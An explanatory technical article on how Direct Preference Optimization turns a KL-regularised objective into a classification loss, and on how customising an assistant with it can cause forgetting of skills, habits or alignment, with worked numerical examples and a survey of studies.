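# Direct Preference Optimization and forgetting when a language model is customised

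## What does it mean to customise a language model to preferences, and what can it forget?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each prompt in the training data comes with two responses, one that someone preferred and one that they rejected, and training makes the model favour responses like the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler way to do what had previously required reinforcement learning. Developers use it to turn a raw model into a general assistant. They can also use it to customise a finished assistant, which means training it further on the preferences of a particular group, such as one profession or one set of users.

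A fully trained assistant can already solve school mathematics, write code and refuse dangerous requests. Customisation data contain few examples of these skills, and further training can make the assistant worse at them. Machine-learning researchers call this forgetting.

### From predicting text to learning preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response:

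$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $t$. The model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes one response more likely, the total probability of the others falls by the same amount.

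After pretraining on a large body of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which takes good responses to a set of prompts and raises their probability token by token. SFT needs finished answers to copy, and it provides no information about what is wrong with an answer that nearly succeeds. A preference pair provides some of that information. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for "winning" and $l$ for "losing").

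To learn from such pairs, one needs a link between how good two responses are and how often people pick one over the other. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. In the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ is

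$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give an even split. A gap of 1 gives a 73% preference and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, so only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. The model also assumes that one set of rewards fits everybody. If half of the annotators want jokes and half want brevity, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their pooled choices describes an average reader who may not exist, and this is a large part of the case for customisation.

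Training against a reward needs a brake, because a policy free to chase a high score can end up far from sensible text. The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

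Suppose the reference model answers a question plainly half the time and with a joke the other half, and that after training the policy jokes in 90% of its answers. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats.

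The asymmetry matters because the divergence weights each response by the policy's own probability, so responses the policy no longer gives add nothing to it. If a reference model adds a safety warning to 1% of its answers and an otherwise identical policy never does, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. A rare behaviour can therefore vanish with almost no penalty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together in two stages, normally after SFT. In the first, developers train a separate reward model $r_\phi$ on the preference pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula turned into a loss. In the second, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

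$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the shift towards joking in the example above improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.037. DPO optimises the same objective but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a single classification loss and no separate reward model.

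In the original pipeline, the reference model is the SFT model, which has not yet been trained on preferences. In customisation, it is normally the finished assistant. The KL penalty then measures distance from the model the developer wants to preserve, so one might expect DPO to customise a model without much forgetting.

### Two datasets of customised preferences

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes general preferences, which rest on values nearly everyone shares, from customised preferences, which are specific to a subgroup of people or a situation. In the paper's example, a good answer to a question about the most valuable films discusses acting and cinematography at a film seminar, but commercial value in a business meeting.

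Cheng and colleagues built the Domain-Specific Preference dataset (DSP) to study such cases. They took 13,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written answers, and had ChatGPT answer each one as an experienced researcher (academy), a corporate manager (business), a talk show host (entertainment) and a poet (literature and art). The original Alpaca answer serves as a fifth, "normal" response. For a given domain, the response from that domain's role counts as better than each of the other four, which gives 52,000 pairs. Cheng and colleagues set these preferences by this rule, without asking readers to judge the responses.

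The other dataset, P-Soups, comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, and concerns style more than subject. It has six preferences in three opposed pairs:

- Expertise: an answer that an elementary school student can follow, or one that only a PhD student in the field could.
- Informativeness: a concise answer, or one with all the background.
- Style: a friendly and witty answer, or an unfriendly one.

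Tulu-30B, an open model, wrote candidate responses to 10,000 prompts, with an added instruction stating the desired preference, and GPT-4 served in place of human annotators. Some of the original comparisons pair two responses that aim at the same preference, and GPT-4 picks the better one. Others pair such a response with a neutral or contrary one.

In *BAPO*, a study of forgetting under personalisation, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) turned both datasets into DPO pairs in which the chosen response fits the target preference and the rejected response fits a different one. This gave them 45,000 training pairs for each P-Soups style and about 50,000 for each DSP domain. They also removed the added instructions from the P-Soups prompts, so the same plain question appears under every preference. A model trained on the concise pairs therefore learns to be concise by default rather than on request.

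Under this rule, a rejected response can be perfectly good, whereas in ordinary preference data it is usually worse for almost any reader because it is wrong, rude or unsafe. For example, one DSP query is a request for a three-sentence description of an armadillo. The academy response describes a small mammal native to the Americas with a hard protective shell, the entertainment response compares the animal to a walking tank, and the literature response rhymes. In the literature dataset, the academy response is rejected, although it is the answer most people would want. The "normal" response is also rejected in all four domains, so on the literature data DPO trains the model to prefer a poetic style to the plain style of a general assistant. The data do nothing to stop the model from losing something valuable along with the plain style, but whether it does is an empirical question.

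### Who uses DPO

Developers of open models still regularly use DPO. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which went through DPO after SFT, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, which used variants of it. All four date from the second half of 2025. However, their developers were finishing their own general models, which is not customisation. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can produce better models.

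DPO needs neither a reward model nor text generation during training, which may appeal to an organisation adapting somebody else's model. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Thomson Reuters, describe adapting aligned third-party models as the common setting. They tested DPO as a way of adapting seven such models to legal and medical material.

### What counts as forgetting

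The simplest measurement is to run the same benchmark before and after training and compare the scores. Thede and colleagues report the relative change,

$$\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{score before}}$$

and sort the results into bands. A fall of less than 1% counts as none, 1–5% as minor, 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major, and anything beyond 20% as catastrophic. Relative change puts very different tests on one scale, but it needs reading with care. A fall from 80 to 76 points is a loss of 5%; a fall from 20 to 16, also four points, is a loss of 20%. Many other papers report plain percentage points, and the two kinds of figure do not compare directly.

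Thede and colleagues define forgetting as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its capabilities, its default behaviour or how reliably it follows instructions. The older definition was narrower and covered mainly lost facts and skills. They support the wider definition with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training on legal data, its scores on a broad knowledge test and an instruction-following test changed by less than 1%, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

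This wide definition covers lost knowledge, changed habits and lost alignment, which are useful to distinguish because they need different tests and remedies.

Knowledge here includes skills. The usual tests are MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) and HumanEval (short Python programs). They should measure the model's best performance under a good prompt, but a low score can also come from a change in how the model answers. For example, if a customised model answers a multiple-choice question in verse and the scoring program can't find an answer letter, the program marks the answer wrong even if the model has retained the fact.

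Habits are what the model does when the prompt doesn't specify, such as how long its answers are, how much it hedges, whether it uses bullet points, and whether it attempts or declines a vague request. A program can measure some of these, and researchers use a second language model to judge others. Whether a change is harmful depends on the purpose. Shorter answers are the goal when a model is customised to be concise, but a defect when it was supposed to learn legal drafting. Thede and colleagues accept this and note that some of the drift they measure reflects trade-offs between applications.

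Lost alignment means earlier safety or honesty training no longer holds, so the model complies with requests it used to refuse or asserts false claims it used to correct. Lee and colleagues test for it with HHH-Alignment, a dataset on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and keep those results separate from their knowledge benchmarks. An overall refusal rate is not enough to detect lost alignment, because it could stay level if the model refused fewer harmful requests but also developed a new fault, refusing more harmless ones.

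Single answers can be hard to classify. Lee and colleagues print replies to a user who asks how much water to put into a melon to make it a watermelon. The starting model explains that these are different fruits and that one cannot be turned into the other. After DPO on the literature preference, the model recommends, in verse, a cup of water for every pound of melon. The customisation was meant to produce the verse. The failure to correct the false premise is a loss, but one answer is not enough to tell whether the model has lost the fact or only the habit of correcting people. Asking it directly whether a melon can become a watermelon would help to settle this.

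### Sampling error on small tests

Some of the benchmarks that researchers use to detect forgetting are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, and *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) offers a curated subset of MMLU with 100. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of that share is

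$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for 100 questions and 3.9 points for 164. At 90% accuracy, it is 3.0 and 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, so a score of 50% on a 100-question test is compatible with a true accuracy from about 40% to 60%.

Even that interval is slightly too narrow. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The paper recommends other formulas for small tests, such as the Wilson interval. Choosing the questions carefully can reduce the error. The 100-question version of MMLU in *tinyBenchmarks* estimates the full benchmark score with an average error under 2%, much better than random questions would. But *tinyBenchmarks*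 also notes that selecting questions based on which models answer them correctly can be unreliable for a model specialised to a domain, as a customised model may well be.

Measuring forgetting means comparing two scores, each with sampling error. If the two tests used unrelated sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. Normally both tests use the same questions, and Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, because the two versions of the model tend to miss the same ones and much of the sampling error cancels. Suppose a customised model misses 8 questions out of 100 that it used to get right, and gets 3 right that it used to miss. Its score has dropped by 5 points with a standard error of about 3.3, which is too small a drop to rule out chance.

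## How does DPO turn a KL-regularised objective into a classification loss?

People hope DPO will preserve an assistant's abilities because the RLHF objective includes a KL penalty, but a DPO training script contains no KL term. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the script's loss from that objective in a few lines of algebra, which show what happens to the penalty.

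In a simple example, the model can give only three responses to a prompt: A is concise, B is long-winded, and C is in the model's usual style. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. A and B are equal to keep the arithmetic simple. In every customisation pair for this prompt, A is chosen and B is rejected. The value of $\beta$ is 0.1.

### The optimal policy

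DPO starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, taken over the prompts in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. RLHF needs reinforcement learning because the responses in this average are sampled from the policy itself and consist of discrete tokens, so one can't simply differentiate the objective. However, the exact solution can be derived mathematically.

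The KL divergence is an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, so it fits inside the same expectation as the reward. Flipping the sign and dividing by $\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log w(x,y)\Big],\qquad w(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. The expression looks like a KL divergence between the policy and $w$. But $w$ isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum repairs this. The sum is the partition function,

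$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and the repaired distribution is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x)\Big]$$

The term $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward.

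Suppose the rewards are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C. Dividing by $\beta$ gives 2, 0 and 1, so the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 7.39, 1 and 2.72. The products are 2.96, 0.40 and 0.54, which add up to $Z=3.90$. Dividing by $Z$ gives the optimal policy probabilities of 0.76, 0.10 and 0.14.

Nobody can compute this sum for a real language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{94}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens, and computing $Z(x)$ requires the probability and reward of every one. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so it can be estimated by sampling. But with $\beta=0.1$, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000, so a few rare responses missing from the sample could dominate the true sum. The closed form was already known in 2023, but Rafailov and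 colleagues say it was hard to use because estimating $Z(x)$ takes so much computation.

### From reward to loss

Rafailov and colleagues therefore read the formula backwards. Instead of computing the optimal policy from a reward, they asked which reward a given policy is optimal for. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

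The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses the policy gives more often than the reference model does, and negative for those it gives less often. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.064 for A, −0.136 for B and −0.036 for C. Each is lower than the original reward by $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.136 here.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

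$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This cancellation makes DPO practical because it leaves only four probabilities, one from each of the two models for each of the two responses, and these take little compute to calculate. It is also why DPO needs pairs. If the data were single responses with scores, there would be nothing to subtract, and $Z(x)$ would stay in the equation.

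The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and to look for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. That means minimising the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ of the policy in the place of a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

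The DPO loss is the ordinary loss of a binary classifier. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat it as one whose input is a prompt with two responses, whose label records which response people preferred, and whose ideal output is the log-odds of that preference. Unusually, this classifier has no output of its own. Its score for a response is the change in the language model's probability for that response, so training can improve the classifier only by changing the probabilities the model assigns to responses.

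Training with an implicit reward does not limit which reward functions DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the response. This difference does not affect the predicted preferences or the optimal policy.

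In the running example, training starts with the policy equal to the reference model. All log ratios are zero, so the model implied by the loss gives "A over B" a probability of 1/2, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.693$. Suppose training then makes A 100 times as likely as B. The two were equally likely in the reference model, so the difference between the log ratios is $\ln 100\approx 4.605$. Multiplying by $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.461, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.461)\approx 0.489$.

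That is a small fall for such a large change in behaviour. Since $\sigma(0.461)\approx 0.613$, a policy that has almost stopped giving B corresponds to a prediction that 61% of readers prefer A. Conversely, if 61% of readers do prefer A, the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective gives A 100 times as often as B. If A is the chosen response in every pair in the data, the loss keeps falling as the ratio rises well past 100.

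### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(g_w-g_l\big)\Big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log probability under the policy, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected response. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which cancels the leading minus sign. The term $g_w$ then pushes the parameters towards making the chosen response more likely, and $-g_l$ pushes them towards making the rejected response less likely. Because both terms act on the same parameters, neither effect is guaranteed.

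The sigmoid in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward of the rejected response is far above that of the chosen one, and approaches 0 when it is far below, so training concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

"Wrong" has a narrow meaning here, because the weight depends on how probabilities have changed since the start of training, not on which response the model is more likely to give. At the first step, every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5, including pairs that the reference model already orders correctly. If the reference model had given A a probability of 0.79 and B only 0.01, the loss on "A over B" would still have started at 0.693, and training would still have pushed the two further apart. Wills and colleagues accordingly measure DPO's accuracy by how often the policy shifts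 towards the preferred response relative to the reference model. A policy can score perfectly on this measure and still give the rejected response more often than the preferred one.

The weight falls as training proceeds, but slowly when $\beta$ is small. The weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.39 once A is 100 times as likely as B, and it reaches 0.25 only when A is about 59,000 times as likely.

Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline without the weight, called unlikelihood training. It raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with no reference model. When summarising Reddit posts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A log probability has no lower limit, so the objective can always improve by making the rejected response even less likely. In DPO, the gain from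 doing so shrinks as the margin grows.

### The two roles of β

In the RLHF objective, $\beta$ is the amount of average reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. In the loss, $\beta$ scales the log-ratio margin, as the derivation in *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes. It therefore sets how strong a preference is predicted from a given change in the policy's probabilities.

The two roles go together. If a fraction $p$ of readers prefers A to B, the loss is lowest when the odds of A against B have grown, relative to the reference model, by a factor of

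$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the example, the reference odds are 1, so this factor is simply how many times as likely as B the policy should make A:

| $\beta$ | 61.3% of readers prefer A | 90% of readers prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | about $10^{19}$ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 81 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Rafailov and colleagues used all of these values. Their default was 0.1, they set $\beta$ to 0.5 for the Reddit summaries, and in one experiment they tried settings from 0.05 to 5. At the low end, the KL penalty still allows the model to almost completely suppress a response that a tenth of readers prefer.

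$\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 makes the first gradient ten times as large, even though the target policy is then much closer to the reference model. Optimisers such as RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, divide each gradient by its recent typical size, so this scaling has little effect on the step size in practice.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

The algebra establishes that the two methods have the same optimum, under several assumptions.

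The first assumption is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The DPO loss depends on it, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that the formula linking reward and policy doesn't, so that formula can be combined with other models of preference. Wills and colleagues give an exact test of the assumption: for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. Suppose 61.3% of readers prefer A to B and 61.3% prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry then requires that 71.5% prefer A to C. If only 61.3% do, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons, even though readers rank the responses consistently. Wills and colleagues prove that neither a larger model nor more data can remove the resulting error.

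Even if preferences pass this test, the data have to cover the responses that matter. The equivalence result in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) assumes infinitely many comparisons between responses drawn from the reference model, so every pair among A, B and C would be compared. A dataset that compares only A with B contains no information about the reward of C, and no term in the loss involves it.

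The model also has to be capable of representing the optimal policy, $\pi^*$. Shi and colleagues prove that, with infinite data, DPO and RLHF both reach $\pi^*$ if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy model can represent $\pi^*$. If only the reward model meets its condition, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it can still look for the best policy among those available. If only the policy model does, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF trains against an inaccurate reward that DPO doesn't use.

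With finite data, Shi and colleagues find an advantage for RLHF even when both models are good enough. In a simple task they constructed, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. DPO's estimation error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, while a reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter has an error of roughly $(k\log d)/n$. With ten relevant features out of 1,000, the first rate is more than ten times the second, ignoring constants. Real rewards may not be sparse in this way, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over directly to language models.

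*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also requires the optimal RLHF policy to give the chosen response more often than the rejected one, but this proposed condition is more doubtful. It can fail when the reference model gives the rejected response far more often. Suppose the reference model gives response B 1,000 times as often as response A. With $\beta=0.1$, a 61% preference for A multiplies the odds of A by 100, so the optimal policy still gives B ten times as often as A.

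As Yang and colleagues point out, DPO can lower its loss in this situation while the policy still favours the response that people like less. They acknowledge that the optimal RLHF policy does the same. Neither the derivation nor the proof by Shi and colleagues requires the chosen response to be the more likely one. The example shows that reaching the optimum shared by DPO and RLHF does not guarantee good behaviour when the reference model is far from what people want.

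All these results concern the global minimum of the loss. A training run makes a limited number of passes over a limited dataset and stops before reaching that minimum.

### Where the KL penalty went

DPO regularises the policy in the sense that its loss refers to the reference model at every step. The log ratios measure the policy's distance from that model, and $\beta$ controls how far a given preference can move it. But training computes only the log probabilities of the responses in the dataset, without sampling from the policy or calculating a KL divergence. A developer has to generate responses and measure the divergence separately to know how far the policy has moved.

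Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, make the hidden penalty visible. Write $\rho$ for the log ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Near the reference model, where $\rho$ is small, the DPO loss on a pair is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\rho+\frac{\beta^{2}}{8}\,\rho^{2}$$

The second term rewards the policy for moving towards the chosen response. The third term, which acts as the regulariser, penalises the square of that movement. When A is 100 times as likely as B, the second term lowers the loss by 0.230 and the third raises it by 0.027, about a ninth as much.

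Tang and colleagues compare this with the true KL divergence. The gradient of the KL divergence also comes from a squared log ratio, but it is averaged over responses that the current policy generates, while DPO averages over the pairs in the dataset, whatever their source. Both penalties are smallest at the reference model, but they can differ everywhere else. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) concludes that such losses constrain the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses without keeping either probability near its reference value.

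In the example, one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.792, 0.008 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.099, 0.001 and 0.9. Both make A about 100 times as likely as B, so the DPO loss on the pair A and B is about 0.489 for both policies, even though the first is 0.51 nats from the reference model and the second is 1.21 nats from it. The RLHF objective would distinguish between them.

Tang and colleagues also measured the squared penalty and the KL divergence while training models to summarise text. The two rose together when $\beta$ was large, but were only weakly connected when it was small. In runs where they did move together, using a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic loss, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32. Small changes in the penalty, which training controls, therefore went with much larger changes in the KL divergence,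 which the objective was supposed to limit.

So in practice $\beta$ still works as a control, but only loosely. In the DPO runs, $\beta=0.01$ easily produced a large KL divergence and worse summaries, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter preference model used in place of human readers. Setting $\beta=100$ kept the policy so close to its starting point that it could hardly improve. A value of about 1 did best over the whole of training. The number of training steps also mattered, because a policy could reach a given divergence with different values of $\beta$ if training stopped at the right moment.

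Online reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training and applies the KL penalty to each one. Some implementations also adjust the penalty's strength when the policy drifts too fast. Lambert calls DPO's KL distance "static" by comparison, because the dataset and $\beta$ determine the optimal policy before training begins.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues measured the KL divergence in their first experiment, which tested how well DPO optimises the objective it is derived from. The task was to complete a film review from its opening words so that the review was positive. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. They used a sentiment classifier to choose the preferred continuation in each pair. The classifier also served as the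 true reward, so they could score every policy exactly.

The DPO paper then compared methods and settings across 22 training runs, recording the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, the difference must come from how well they optimise it. The result strongly supported the claim that DPO loses nothing by skipping reinforcement learning.

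The conditions suited DPO, however, because the reference model had written all the responses, so the pairs covered the text it was likely to produce. In the customisation datasets DSP and P-Soups, other models wrote the responses. The KL measurements also used only film-review prompts, and a small divergence on those doesn't show whether the policy changed on other kinds of prompt.

The second experiment used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones that people had written. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, more so than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned $\beta$, so more tuning might have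 improved DPO's results.

Four points is a small lead, and Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human ones in direct comparisons between the two methods. People preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when told to look for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time without that instruction, so the instructions changed which method came out ahead. The main results use the instructions that included concision because GPT-4 then agreed better with people overall.

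For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless of two replies. No suitable fine-tuned model was available, so they first trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen replies and used the result as the reference model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies GPT-4 rated above the chosen replies in the test set. It performed about as well as generating 128 replies and using a reward model to select the best, which takes far too much computation for normal use. The comparison with PPO was weak here because the only PPO model available was a public one, and they found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model.

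The last test comes closest to measuring what a model can do outside its training data. Rafailov and colleagues had the two policies trained on Reddit posts summarise news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Against human-written summaries, DPO won 36% of comparisons at temperature 0 and PPO won 26%. At temperature 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. They called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. However, the test applied the same skill to a new kind of text, and they didn't compare either policy with the model from before preference training, so it can't show whether either policy lost any abilities.

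Later work was less favourable on generalisation. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that DPO's implicit reward is significantly worse than a separately trained reward model at judging responses unlike those in the training data. The two findings are compatible, because Lin and colleagues tested the implicit reward as a judge, while the news test scored text the policies wrote.

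## What would DPO preserve if it reached its theoretical optimum?

If DPO training worked perfectly, the policy would reach the optimum of the RLHF objective, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If an ability disappears even at that optimum, the objective permits its loss, and better optimisation won't bring it back.

In the running example, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and $\beta=0.1$, suppose the new rewards are 0.23 for A (concise), −0.23 for B (long-winded) and 0 for C (the usual style). The gap of 0.46 between A and B corresponds to the earlier mild preference, with 61% of readers choosing A. The multipliers are 9.97, 0.10 and 1, so the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.943, 0.009 and 0.047. This policy is about 0.71 nats from the reference model.

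The developer asked for the fall in B, but C also loses three quarters of its probability, even though its reward equals the average reward of the reference model's answers. A response keeps its probability only if its reward equals $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.144 here, and loses probability if its reward is lower. This threshold is never below the reference model's average reward, so a response with average reward can't gain probability and usually loses some.

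C would also beat B with 56% of readers, so it could be the chosen response in a preference pair and still become rarer at the optimum. Only the response with the highest reward is guaranteed not to become rarer. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) notes in a proof that this response's probability never falls below the reference value.

### Behaviour that the optimum keeps

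For any two responses to the same prompt, the partition function cancels and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds don't change. If C's reward were also 0.23, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C would be 0.66, 0.007 and 0.33, with A still twice as likely as C.

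If every response to a prompt has the same reward, whether high or low, the model's distribution over those responses doesn't change. At the optimum, an assistant customised to prefer one legal citation style over another should write Python exactly as before, provided that all Python programs written for a given prompt have the same reward.

A preference for concise or friendly answers rarely meets that condition. Every answer has a length and a tone, so such a preference favours some answers over others on almost any prompt, including a mathematics problem. The P-Soups preferences are of this kind, so the guarantee of an unchanged distribution covers few prompts for them. On the other prompts, only the weaker guarantee about responses with equal rewards applies.

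If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the optimum does too, because multiplying zero by $e^{r/\beta}$ leaves zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the converse, that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimum. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the first case doesn't arise, and the second result guarantees little because the optimum's probability could still be one in a billion. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, similarly notes that any positive $\beta$ prevents total collapse onto bad answers, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to it as $\beta$ shrinks.

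A more useful result limits how much each response's probability can change. If $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a prompt, no response's probability at the optimum can rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. In the example, this factor is about 100, so a safety warning that appears in 1% of the reference model's answers could drop no lower than 0.01%. With $\beta=0.01$, the same rewards would allow a factor of about $10^{20}$, which is too large to protect the warning.

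### Customisation adds a reward to the old ones

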